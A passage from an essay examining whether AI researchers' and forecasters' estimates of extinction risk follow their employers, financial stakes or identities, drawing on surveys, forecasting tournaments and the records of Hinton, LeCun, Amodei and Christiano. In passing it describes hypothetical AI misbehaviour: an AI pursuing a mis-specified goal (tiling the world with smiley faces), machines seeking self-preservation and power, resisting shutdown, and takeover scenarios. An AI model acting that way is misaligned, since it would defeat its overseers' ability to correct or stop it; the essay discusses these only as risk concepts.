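| General public | 60.3% | 82.3% |

The industry toxicologists hardly differed from the academics on the first statement, as they should have if they were simply calmer people or thought less of animal tests. This seems to be stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than a difference in risk estimates alone would be. It resembles Russell's complaint that AI researchers who normally expect progress suddenly doubted it when someone raised the dangers.

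But members of the public, most of whom had no job at stake, also trusted animal tests more when the tests found cancer. Many people already think chemicals are dangerous, so they find a study that confirms this more believable. An industry toxicologist who has handled a chemical for years without seeing anyone fall ill might doubt a finding of harm for a similar reason.

Slovic and colleagues are cautious about why toxicologists' opinions varied with their employers. Each group had at most 60 people, and fewer than a third of the Canadian toxicologists who received the survey completed it. Those in industry also had more experience testing products and working with humans, while the academics did more laboratory research on animals and cells. Technical judgments varied with gender and political outlook too. The survey doesn't establish how much of the difference between employers came from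 salaries, experience or the kind of people who took each job.

### Tobacco and drug research

The largest difference comes from research on passive smoking. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covered 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

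The BMJ news report *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* said that reviewers with tobacco ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, but this misreads an odds ratio. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 among tobacco-linked reviews and 10 to 65 among the others. Dividing the first by the second gives about 94, which falls to 88 after Barnes and Bero adjust for factors such as review quality. Since 94% of the tobacco-linked reviews and 13% of the others found no harm, the tobacco-linked reviews were about seven times as likely to do so.

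A sevenfold difference is still very large. Later research also shows that the reviews that found passive smoking harmless were wrong. *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2015) combined 16 meta-analyses and found that passive smoking significantly raises the risk of eleven diseases. In the terms of the invented example, reviewers without tobacco ties had a 13% chance of giving a false "low", and those with ties had a 94% chance. A reader who knew about a reviewer's tobacco ties could have learned almost nothing from the review. But according to the BMJ, about three quarters of the articles did not say who had paid for them.

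It is unclear from the figures whether the money changed anyone's mind, because tobacco companies could look for scientists who already doubted the danger and pay them to write. Anyone who accuses a particular reviewer of bias needs to know which happened, but a reader trying to decide about passive smoking didn't, because the review was equally uninformative in both cases.

The tobacco case is also extreme. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, examined comparisons between company-sponsored drug and medical-device studies and other studies. The sponsored studies had favourable results about 1.27 times as often as the others, and favourable conclusions about 1.34 times as often. If 50 of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

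Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Companies may choose weak treatments as comparisons or leave disappointing results unpublished. They may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs they have good reason to think will work, which would not be bias. Drug companies have billions of dollars at stake, yet the gap is far smaller than in the tobacco reviews. Drug trials have protocols, control groups and regulators, while a reviewer of existing studies mostly just needs a journal to accept the review. Estimates of extinction risk are even less constrained than those reviews.

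### Identity and prior beliefs

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has the best-known theory of how identity affects people's judgment of evidence, which he calls identity-protective cognition. People accept or reject evidence partly according to what their group believes, because disagreeing with the group can lose them friends and standing. Being wrong about climate change does an individual almost no harm, since one person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate. A similar argument applies to AI, since a researcher's own estimate hardly affects whether AI kills everyone but may determine who will work with them.

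In an experiment published as *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and his colleagues showed about 1,100 American adults a small table of numbers. Some were told it showed whether a skin cream cured a rash, and others whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. The right answer required comparing proportions, and the more obvious comparison gave the wrong one. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version, but they did better on the gun version mainly when the right answer suited their politics. As a result, the most numerate Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about guns than the least numerate ones. Kahan's explanation is that numerate people used their skill only when the easy answer was unwelcome. If he is right, technical ability may give AI experts better ways to defend their existing views. Later attempts to replicate the finding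 about numerate people have had mixed results.

In 2020 the psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a deeper objection, that many experiments of this kind cannot separate the wish to protect an identity from an honest difference in prior beliefs. This is a version of the observational equivalence problem that Hutmacher and colleagues describe. A table that supports gun control may be unwelcome to a reader, but it may also simply surprise them. Someone who has read ten studies that found one thing is right to look harder at an eleventh that finds the opposite.

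The lawsuit and the company valuation largely avoid this objection. Participants had no prior opinion about the motorcycle accident in Texas, and they were randomly assigned to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side. Experimenters can't assign someone a forty-year career in neural networks the way they can assign the role of seller's adviser for an hour. The evidence that a role can bias people is therefore better than the evidence that an identity can, even though Hutmacher and colleagues suspect that identity is the stronger influence.

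### How far the results apply to AI

The people in these experiments always knew which answer suited them. Plaintiffs wanted a large award, for example, and sellers wanted a high price. LeCun's position at Meta was fairly similar, because low estimates suited a company that gave its models away. It is harder to say which answer suits a researcher at Anthropic, since even LeCun and Marcus disagree about whether warnings cost the company money. If the researcher doesn't know which estimate would suit the company, the results for plaintiffs and sellers give little idea of which way the estimate would move.

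The disagreement over AI risk is too large for either charge to explain easily. The sellers' advisers gave valuations 1.8 times as high as the buyers' advisers did. If stakes had a similar effect on estimates of AI risk, they might turn a 10% into an 18% or a 5.6%, but not into LeCun's 0.01%, which is a thousand times lower than 10%. Stakes might distort probabilities more than prices, particularly when nobody can check the probabilities, but their effect would have to be far larger in AI than it was in the laboratory to explain most of that gap directly.

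Bias could lower an expert's risk estimate indirectly, by affecting whether the expert accepts the basic argument. Someone who thinks that a machine will seek power as a step towards almost any goal may well put the risk at 10%, while someone who rejects this may put it close to zero. A modest bias in that one judgment could therefore change the estimate a lot. The tobacco reviewers also faced a yes-or-no question, and the widest difference appeared there.

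Most of these studies had an answer to check against, such as the judge's award, the coins in the jar or, eventually, the number of people who fell ill. An experimenter could randomly assign people to prepare a case on behalf of an AI company or a safety charity, then ask for their private estimates of extinction risk. A gap between the two groups' estimates would be evidence of bias. But the experimenter could not reward accuracy, as Moore and his colleagues did, or tell which group was further from the truth.

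## Surveys and forecasting panels: do estimates follow employers?

No one seems to have run that experiment on AI risk. The closest evidence comes from surveys that compare experts' answers by employer. Selection can distort these comparisons, both through hiring and because researchers choose whether to respond. Still, if salaries and shares strongly lowered estimates, company researchers should give noticeably lower ones than academics. In the largest survey to ask both groups for a probability of extinction, their median answers were the same.

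### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field's survey best fits the charge against low estimates, but it is also the smallest. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 10% replied. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field averaged the ratings by type of job. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

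| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

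The averages in the first row are in the order that critics of low estimates would expect, but industry and academia are only 0.3 points apart, and the industry average comes from very few people. Field's percentages for each type of job correspond to whole numbers of people if 86 respondents stated their job, which would put 14 of them (16.3%) in industry. The industry averages are also consistent with a group of 14. If two of those people had disagreed with the first statement instead of agreeing, the industry average would have been 3.29, almost the same as the academics'.

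The safety researchers' averages are consistent with a group of seven people, most of whom came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded Field's research. Their estimates differ from everyone else's by far more than industry estimates differ from academic ones. Selection could explain most of that gap, because people who think the danger is overstated rarely take jobs in AI safety.

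In the last three rows, the industry respondents sounded slightly more worried than the academics. In the final row, they were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, although a commercial stake should perhaps show most clearly there, because safety work takes companies' time and money. With 14 people, that could easily be chance too.

### Unfamiliarity as a rival explanation

Field thinks some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Of his respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the technical term for Russell's point that a machine will seek self-preservation as a step towards almost any goal. Similarly, 58% knew at most the name of "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that have become more capable than people. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always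 turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Yampolskiy distinguished sceptics who never read the literature from those with a conflict of interest, and Field's figures suggest that there are many in the first group.

The link between unfamiliarity and scepticism is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was -0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. Fear of AI may also lead to familiarity, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it.

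Field's survey included a small experiment. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. In one passage, Russell explained why advanced AI might be dangerous. Another, the baseline, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. People's views barely moved, and Field found no significant difference between the passages. He could have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people got past this stage and a short excerpt can't convey a whole literature. But if unfamiliarity were the main cause of low estimates, Russell's explanation would probably have made more difference.

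Unfamiliarity can also result from a motive. Bengio says he avoided the issue for several years after reading Russell's book. A researcher who would rather not know about a danger can leave the papers unread and then truthfully say in a survey that the terms are new to them. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to find out why people hadn't read the papers.

### The same median in companies and universities

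Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they emailed about 20,000 people who had published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those whose email addresses worked.

One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". The median was 5% among both academics and people in industry. Another question asked everyone to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity. The table gives the median for each.

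| Employer | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad, such as extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 12.75% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Academia | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

The company researchers expected somewhat more good from AI, but they were just as worried about catastrophe. A wish to think well of their employers' products might explain their optimism about the benefits. Their figure in the last column is no lower than the other researchers', so it doesn't support the charge that such motives lower risk estimates.

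The result is also some evidence against the idea that company staff exaggerate the danger to advertise their products, which would raise their estimates. The two effects could cancel out, but that would be quite a coincidence. People also have little reason to advertise in an anonymous questionnaire.

The matching medians are limited evidence. "Industry" includes both someone who improves a bank's fraud detection and someone at OpenAI with millions of dollars in shares. Some academics have company money too, and LeCun held a university chair while he worked for Meta. The groups' stakes therefore differ less than their names suggest. People also tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can stay at 5% even if many answers below it drop from 4% to 1%.

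Grace and colleagues' data also allow a rough test of the identity version of the charge, that researchers give low estimates because they don't want to believe their life's work is dangerous. If that is true, those with the longest careers should give the lowest estimates. Of all respondents, 57.8% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. The share was 54.4% among those with at least five years in their current field, 51.4% among those with at least ten and 48% among those with at least twenty.

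The figures lean slightly in the direction the identity version predicts, but Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. Someone who has worked in AI for twenty years has also seen more predictions about it fail, which is a reasonable ground for doubt. Nearly half of these veterans still gave an estimate of at least 5%.

People who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them only a little. This fits Field's explanation, but Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about the subject because they are worried. They also report a much bigger difference, which looks like a mistake. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In another, the median for people who had thought more is 5%, so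 no more than half of them can have given an answer above 10%.

### Who answered and who paid

Most of the people Grace and colleagues contacted did not reply. The team looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not, and found that industry researchers were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not. Most of the characteristics they checked had no significant link to people's answers about when human-level AI would arrive or how it would turn out. Giving industry answers more weight would not change the 5% median, because industry respondents and the other respondents both had that median. But company researchers who ignore such a survey may think differently from those who fill it in, for instance because they consider the subject silly.

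Critics have suspected the opposite problem, that worried people were keener to take part. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, answers them in the project's *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. More tellingly, respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of such machines, and so are unlikely to have signed up out of fear, also gave a median of 5%.

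A survey at Harvard shows how different the answers can be when worried people select themselves. Before a public event on AI and existential risk, the audience answered a question adapted from Grace's, and their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Part of the difference from Grace's result may come from the changed wording or from progress in AI since 2023, but people who choose to attend such an event are not a random sample.

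Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work to reduce AI risk, funded Grace's survey. A high risk estimate suits them because it makes their other grants look more worthwhile. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little incentive to please anyone. She adds that it would be strange to spend around $100,000 on payments to make the sample less biased and then bias the result on purpose.

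The point about easy funding is weaker than it looks, because the earlier surveys' findings may be part of the reason the money is easy to find. It matters more that Grace and colleagues have published their questions and anonymised data, so a critic who suspects the funders can check for leading questions or rerun the figures.

Surveys that asked different questions found different levels of concern. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which researchers from two of the same conferences gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in its target population answered.

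Opinion may also have changed since 2023. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 and released the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes their outlook as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. The two questions are too different to measure a change. But shares in AI companies have become far more valuable since 2023, so estimates could have begun to differ by employer in ways the older figures would miss.

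### What company researchers worry about

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, deliberately avoided asking for probabilities in the survey they report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part without payment, and they analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only the people whose answers the team used. Both rates are well below the 15% for Grace's survey.

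The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%), while 3% named existential risk. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers herself, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this last share was much the same in academia and industry.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the emphasis on extinction among people who work on AI safety. But it's compatible with Grace's 5%, because the two questions measure different things. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity and is certain to flood the internet with misinformation might well name misinformation instead of extinction. Another 4% of the London answers were about keeping AI under control or in line with human values, and some of those people may have had extinction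 in mind.

Critics could allege a motive for either research team. AI Impacts has funders who worry about extinction, and it publicises a figure that makes this worry look common. The London researchers, who think extinction gets too much attention, publicise a figure that makes the worry look rare. Both teams print their questions, so readers can check what each figure means.

O'Donovan and colleagues compared universities, companies and the public sector because they expected the different incentives to affect people's worries. They found that company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Of the larger surveys' results, this comes closest to supporting the charge that motivated reasoning lies behind low estimates. But "the risks of AI" could mean anything from cheating in exams to extinction, and a person can think the public worries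 too much about cheating and too little about extinction.

Company researchers were also more likely than university researchers to name hype (7% to 4%) or jobs (9% to 7%) as their main worry. Almost none of them named harm to the environment, compared with 2% of university researchers. The gaps on hype and the environment are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the team doesn't report how likely that is for jobs. These answers only partly match the companies' interests, since AI companies would benefit from less concern about the environment but not from more concern about hype.

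The question about training data is a better test because the companies have an obvious interest in the answer. They need enormous amounts of text and images, and getting permission for each item would be extremely expensive. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether companies should train models only on work whose creators had explicitly agreed. Among university researchers, 47% said yes, compared with 43% of those in industry, and the difference was not significant. If company researchers' opinions closely followed their employers' interests, the gap should have been much bigger.

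The Pew Research Center found a wider gap in a survey of 1,013 American AI experts, published in 2025. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. People often think better of an organisation once they work there, and they may also know more about it. But Pew was measuring trust in companies, not the risk of extinction. An engineer could trust her own employer and still expect another company or a government to cause a disaster.

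### Forecasters outside the AI industry

Superforecasters are generalists with strong forecasting records. Most do not make a living from AI, so they have less at stake than any of these researchers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put 88 of them in a tournament with experts on AI and other dangers. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade the others. Grace and colleagues give each group's median, with a range that probably contains the true median.

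| Group | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% range for the median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The lowest estimates came from the people with the least to gain from AI. As with Gebru and Bender, money from AI companies can't explain these low estimates. The AI experts' median was about eight times as high, although the two groups' ranges overlap.

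The people who study existential risk for a living gave the highest figure in the table. This seems to support the charge of motivated reasoning against high estimates more than the one against low estimates. But selection alone could produce this order, because most people who put that risk at 0.38% would choose a different career.

Superforecasters might also have biases. They made their names on questions that mostly had an answer within a year or two, where a forecast that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right. The habit of forecasting little change could mislead them on a question about 2100. They also have a reputation for sober judgement to protect, which they might damage by predicting the end of the world.

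The tournament's organisers found that the form of a question can matter more than any of this. They asked two groups of college graduates about the risk from AI. One group simply gave a percentage. The other first read examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's answers were almost a million times lower, a much larger gap than the one between Hinton and LeCun.

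Grace doubts that her respondents made this kind of mistake. She says someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to write a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. She may be right about AI researchers, who use probabilities at work. But LeCun compared extinction from AI to an asteroid strike when he gave his figure, and people who start from the risk of an asteroid strike may arrive at very low estimates regardless of who employs them.

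The institute then tried to find out what the disagreement was about. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much, and at the end the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

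The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century therefore seems to concern how soon AI could become powerful enough to do such damage. People who needed to believe that AI was harmless would be unlikely to give an estimate as high as 30%.

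### Checking the forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but some of the tournament's questions about AI progress now have answers. One asked whether an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025.

Grace's respondents misjudged mathematics as well. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematical problem, which has already proved wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a persistent pattern of researchers expecting breakthroughs later than they arrive. Superforecasters had no shares to protect when they gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, so an estimate can be much too low without anyone having a motive.

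These misses are a reason to trust low risk estimates somewhat less if they assume powerful AI is far away. They matter less for LeCun's argument that people will control AI's goals, which doesn't depend on when powerful AI arrives. A forecaster could also predict benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong about whether AI will turn against people.

The institute now surveys a standing panel every month about what AI will be able to do and how it will affect society. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, industry leaders, other experts, people with strong forecasting records and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports new estimates that panelists gave in spring 2026 of when AI would reach various milestones and how it would affect the United States over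 the next 20 years.

In *Introducing LEAP*, the institute wrote that the panel's average expert saw a 28% chance of slow progress and a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. A reader who had checked the full report replied that this summary seriously misreported the answers.

The panel's predictions about the next few years will be easier to score than the tournament's estimates of extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* does similar work, comparing a survey from the start of that year with what happened. If company experts turned out to underestimate progress more than academics with the same knowledge, that would be some evidence that their position affects their judgement. The evidence would be indirect, because a company usually wants people to believe that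 its technology is advancing quickly.

### A survey that could isolate a stake

All of these comparisons use a person's job as a stand-in for their financial stake. A better survey would ask people what their shares are worth and how much income they would lose if they publicly changed their minds. It could then compare colleagues who do similar work at the same company but joined at different times, since early employees often hold far more valuable shares. Selection would still be a problem, because people who joined early may have had different views from those who joined later.

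Surveying the same people before and after an AI company's stock-market listing would help test whether financial interests lower risk estimates. A listing lets employees sell their shares for cash, while academics who read the same news about AI gain nothing. Suppose, in an invented case, that employees' average estimate falls from 8% to 6% over the following year, while academics' rises from 7% to 9%. If employees' estimates would otherwise have changed as academics' did, the listing lowered them by four percentage points. The main difficulty is that employees also see unreleased models, which might reassure them for reasons unrelated to money.

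A lottery could provide an even better test. Some research funders already draw lots when they have more good applications than money. If a funder of AI safety research did the same, the winners and losers would be alike on average before the draw, and any later gap between their estimates would come from getting the grant. This would test the charge against high estimates, but it would not show whether the money itself or a year spent working on AI safety had changed the winners' minds, unless the funder gave some of them money for a different subject.

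None of the surveys described here compares people by the value of their shares or assigns a stake at random. A panel that questions the same experts every month could fairly cheaply compare their estimates before and after an AI company's stock market listing, if they were willing to say what they own.

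## People whose interests changed

Several well-known people have left an AI company, founded one or joined the board of one, and their views are on record at various dates. If their interests were driving their risk estimates, the estimates should have changed when their interests did. This is only a rough test, because few of them had published a numerical estimate beforehand.

### Hinton after Google, LeCun after Meta

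Hinton resigned from Google in spring 2023, after about ten years there. He said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers, so he must have been worried before he gave up the salary. His resignation can explain why the public heard about his worry, but not why he had it. Yoshua Bengio became alarmed in the same months without leaving a company. Both men were probably reacting to the sudden improvement in language models.

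It is not known how much Hinton's estimate changed when he left Google. Alexander quotes him putting the chance of destruction "between 10% and 50%" but gives no clear date, and Hinton's better-known figures come from June 2024 and later.

Hinton's record since then is more informative. Warning about AI has brought him a large audience, and a lecture series in Toronto is now named after him. If Andrew Ng is right that praise makes people more alarmist, Hinton's estimate should have risen. But he gave 10% to 20% in both June 2024 and October 2026, although AI had improved enormously in between. His language is still urgent. At the lectures in November 2026, he said that superintelligence was closer than expected (Shivaune Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He may be sticking to a figure he has repeated for years, which would fit Ng's other point, about consistency.

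LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, and soon criticized Meta publicly. According to eWEEK's *AI Godfather Slams Meta's $300M Bet on 29-Year-Old Boss* (2026), he told the *Financial Times* that Meta's new AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had "no experience with research" and predicted that many more people would leave.

In April 2024, while Meta was paying him, he was dismissive of the risk of extinction. He was just as dismissive in October 2026, when he no longer had a reason to protect Meta's open models. This counts against the suspicion that he played down the danger to protect them.

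LeCun's departure counts less against the broader charge, because he exchanged one stake for another. His new company depends on his being right that large language models are "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence", and his reputation depended on the same opinion before and after he left. Anyone who fears that the successors of today's language models will take over must think he is wrong, so he has a new reason to want such fears to be groundless. However, a founder with a rival design could also profit from calling the current models dangerous, and LeCun did call them dangerous in 2023. His departure is therefore evidence about the effect of one employer's interests, but it is little evidence of what he would think with no stake in AI.

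### What Amodei said before he had a company

Alexander writes that the leaders of AI companies were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. His first example is Dario Amodei. On 27 October 2013, Amodei, then a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and three others to discuss the strategy of MIRI, Yudkowsky's charity. The date supports Alexander, since Amodei was discussing AI that might end the world when he had no job in the industry. But in the edited transcript (MIRI 2014), he mostly argues the sceptical side.

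Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the world with tiny smiley faces, because nobody had noticed that it was pursuing smiles and not happiness. Amodei objected that such an AI would have a "very brittle model of the world". He suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would make some other mistake first and so never become a threat. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, found this class of failures implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to inspect the inner workings of an AI that only answers questions.

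When Yudkowsky said that an error could permanently twist the aims of an AI that rewrites its own code, Amodei replied, "Right, clearly." But he criticized the people giving the warnings and thought the danger was more manageable than they did.

By July 2017, after jobs at Google and Baidu, Dario Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, then a nonprofit. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an interview by Wiblin (2017), he said he could see no reason in principle why an AI with general human abilities couldn't destroy humanity. He thought people should take this seriously, at least "as a tail risk", but he disagreed with those at MIRI who considered it the default outcome. He said there was perhaps a better than even chance that it would become clear how to make such systems safe as they came closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm and said he wasn't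 trying to slow AI down.

He seems to have acted on these concerns inside OpenAI too. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of a policy adviser whom Amodei hired in 2017. The adviser gave executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI laboratories. The adviser recalled that OpenAI's president kept asking how the company could raise more money. An internal argument like this is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, because there was no public audience to impress.

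Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and by September 2026 he was calling for slower AI development. His public position became much more alarmed over the same years he acquired an enormous financial stake. This change is what one would expect if the charge that financial interests inflate risk estimates were true, but also if AI had improved faster than he hoped.

*Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017), a blog post from July of that year, helps to separate these explanations. It summarises a conversation that week in which Amodei worried that researchers were getting better at making AI predict and act, but had little practice at giving it complicated goals. He thought the work on goals could catch up if general AI took a long time to arrive, but that the risk would be much higher if general AI needed only extensions of existing methods and "a lot of scaling". Scaling then produced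 the models that alarmed so many people in 2023. Amodei had described this worry four years before he had a company, so his later alarm can be explained without a financial motive.

A financial motive could still have influenced an earlier step in Amodei's reasoning, the belief that scaling will soon produce very powerful AI. That belief makes the danger more pressing, and it is also why investors fund Anthropic. Amodei might have been right about what would make AI dangerous but become too ready to believe it was happening.

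He told Wiblin that he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI", because money would mean something quite different after AGI. That may have been true, but he worked for a nonprofit at the time, and nobody can know in advance how they will reason once their company is preparing to sell shares.

### Christiano leaves OpenAI and comes back

From 2017 to 2021, Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI do what people want, and helped develop the method of training models on human ratings. He then left and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked for the US government on testing advanced models. In September 2026 he renewed his ties to OpenAI by joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

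| Date | Position | What he said about the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Not yet at OpenAI | "Extremely unhappy" with a significant risk of trouble |
| Spring 2023 | Head of a nonprofit | 10% to 20%; about 50/50 for "doom" soon after AI reaches human level |
| September 2026 | Joining the OpenAI Foundation's board | 4% over the next year, 15% over three years |
| 9 November 2026 | On the board | "High risk" of an AI takeover within three years |
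| 16 November 2026 | On the board | Nearer 10% than 1% over the next year |

Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists the 10% to 20% figure, and Alexander quotes the 50/50 remark. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) gives the September figures, and a commenter there quotes his 2016 post. Christiano was clearly worried before OpenAI first employed him and still worried after he left.

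None of Christiano's figures dates from his years at OpenAI, so they can't show whether leaving in 2021 changed his estimate. He may have sounded calmer in those years. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* says the first draft of an essay Christiano wrote in 2019 led journalists to conclude that the risk of a sudden or violent takeover was relatively low.

The commenter did not blame OpenAI for this and gave a similar example from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. In 2017 the charity put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at between 1% and 10%. The commenter believed, based on private correspondence, that more than 80% of specialists put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. 80,000 Hours had no AI shares to protect. People who fear being thought cranks may choose a modest number regardless of who employs them.

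Christiano's return to OpenAI is a more useful test because he published an estimate as he joined and spoke again two months later. Some people expected the job to compromise him. One commenter, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that the affiliation had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave in "low-integrity ways". Others argued about a note in which Christiano apparently said he was writing more softly because he was now a director. The statement said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which one of them still thought was stark for Christiano.

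If joining the board softened his language, his case comes closest of these to a new position making someone sound less worried. But his estimate does not seem to have fallen. On 9 November he opened the Hinton Lectures by calling the risk of a takeover within three years high, and "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). A week later he told Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1% (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

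The increase may be smaller than it looks. The coin flip assumes that nobody slows down, while the 15% from September allows for a slowdown. Measured as a ratio, 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1%, since 10 is two and a half times 4, and 4 is four times 1. Christiano had also said in September that his numbers roughly conveyed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He may have raised his estimate for the coming year a lot or hardly at all.

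Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano explained his growing worry by pointing to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. So the evidence changed soon after his role did. A critic could reply that a member of a safety committee matters more when the danger is greater. But in the same interview, Christiano made a demand that would be expensive for OpenAI. He thought its security was too weak to stop thieves from taking its methods, and said that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms "right now". He spoke as a private citizen and says he owns no OpenAI shares, so this would cost the company far more than him.

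Alexander's October 2026 list of people who left AI companies and then warned about AI risk includes Christiano. That description was accurate for 2023, but when the list came out, Christiano had been on the board for about a month.

### Shares at risk

A person can keep a stake in a company after leaving it. Christiano confirmed in the discussion of his statement that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which he had not previously mentioned in public. Another commenter said the agreement forbade departing staff to criticise the company, and that those who revealed it could lose the value of their shares. Christiano disputed the legal analysis behind this description. The agreement concerned OpenAI and didn't stop him from warning about AI in general. Bove (2023) reported in May that a "full-blown A.I. takeover scenario" was on Christiano's mind.

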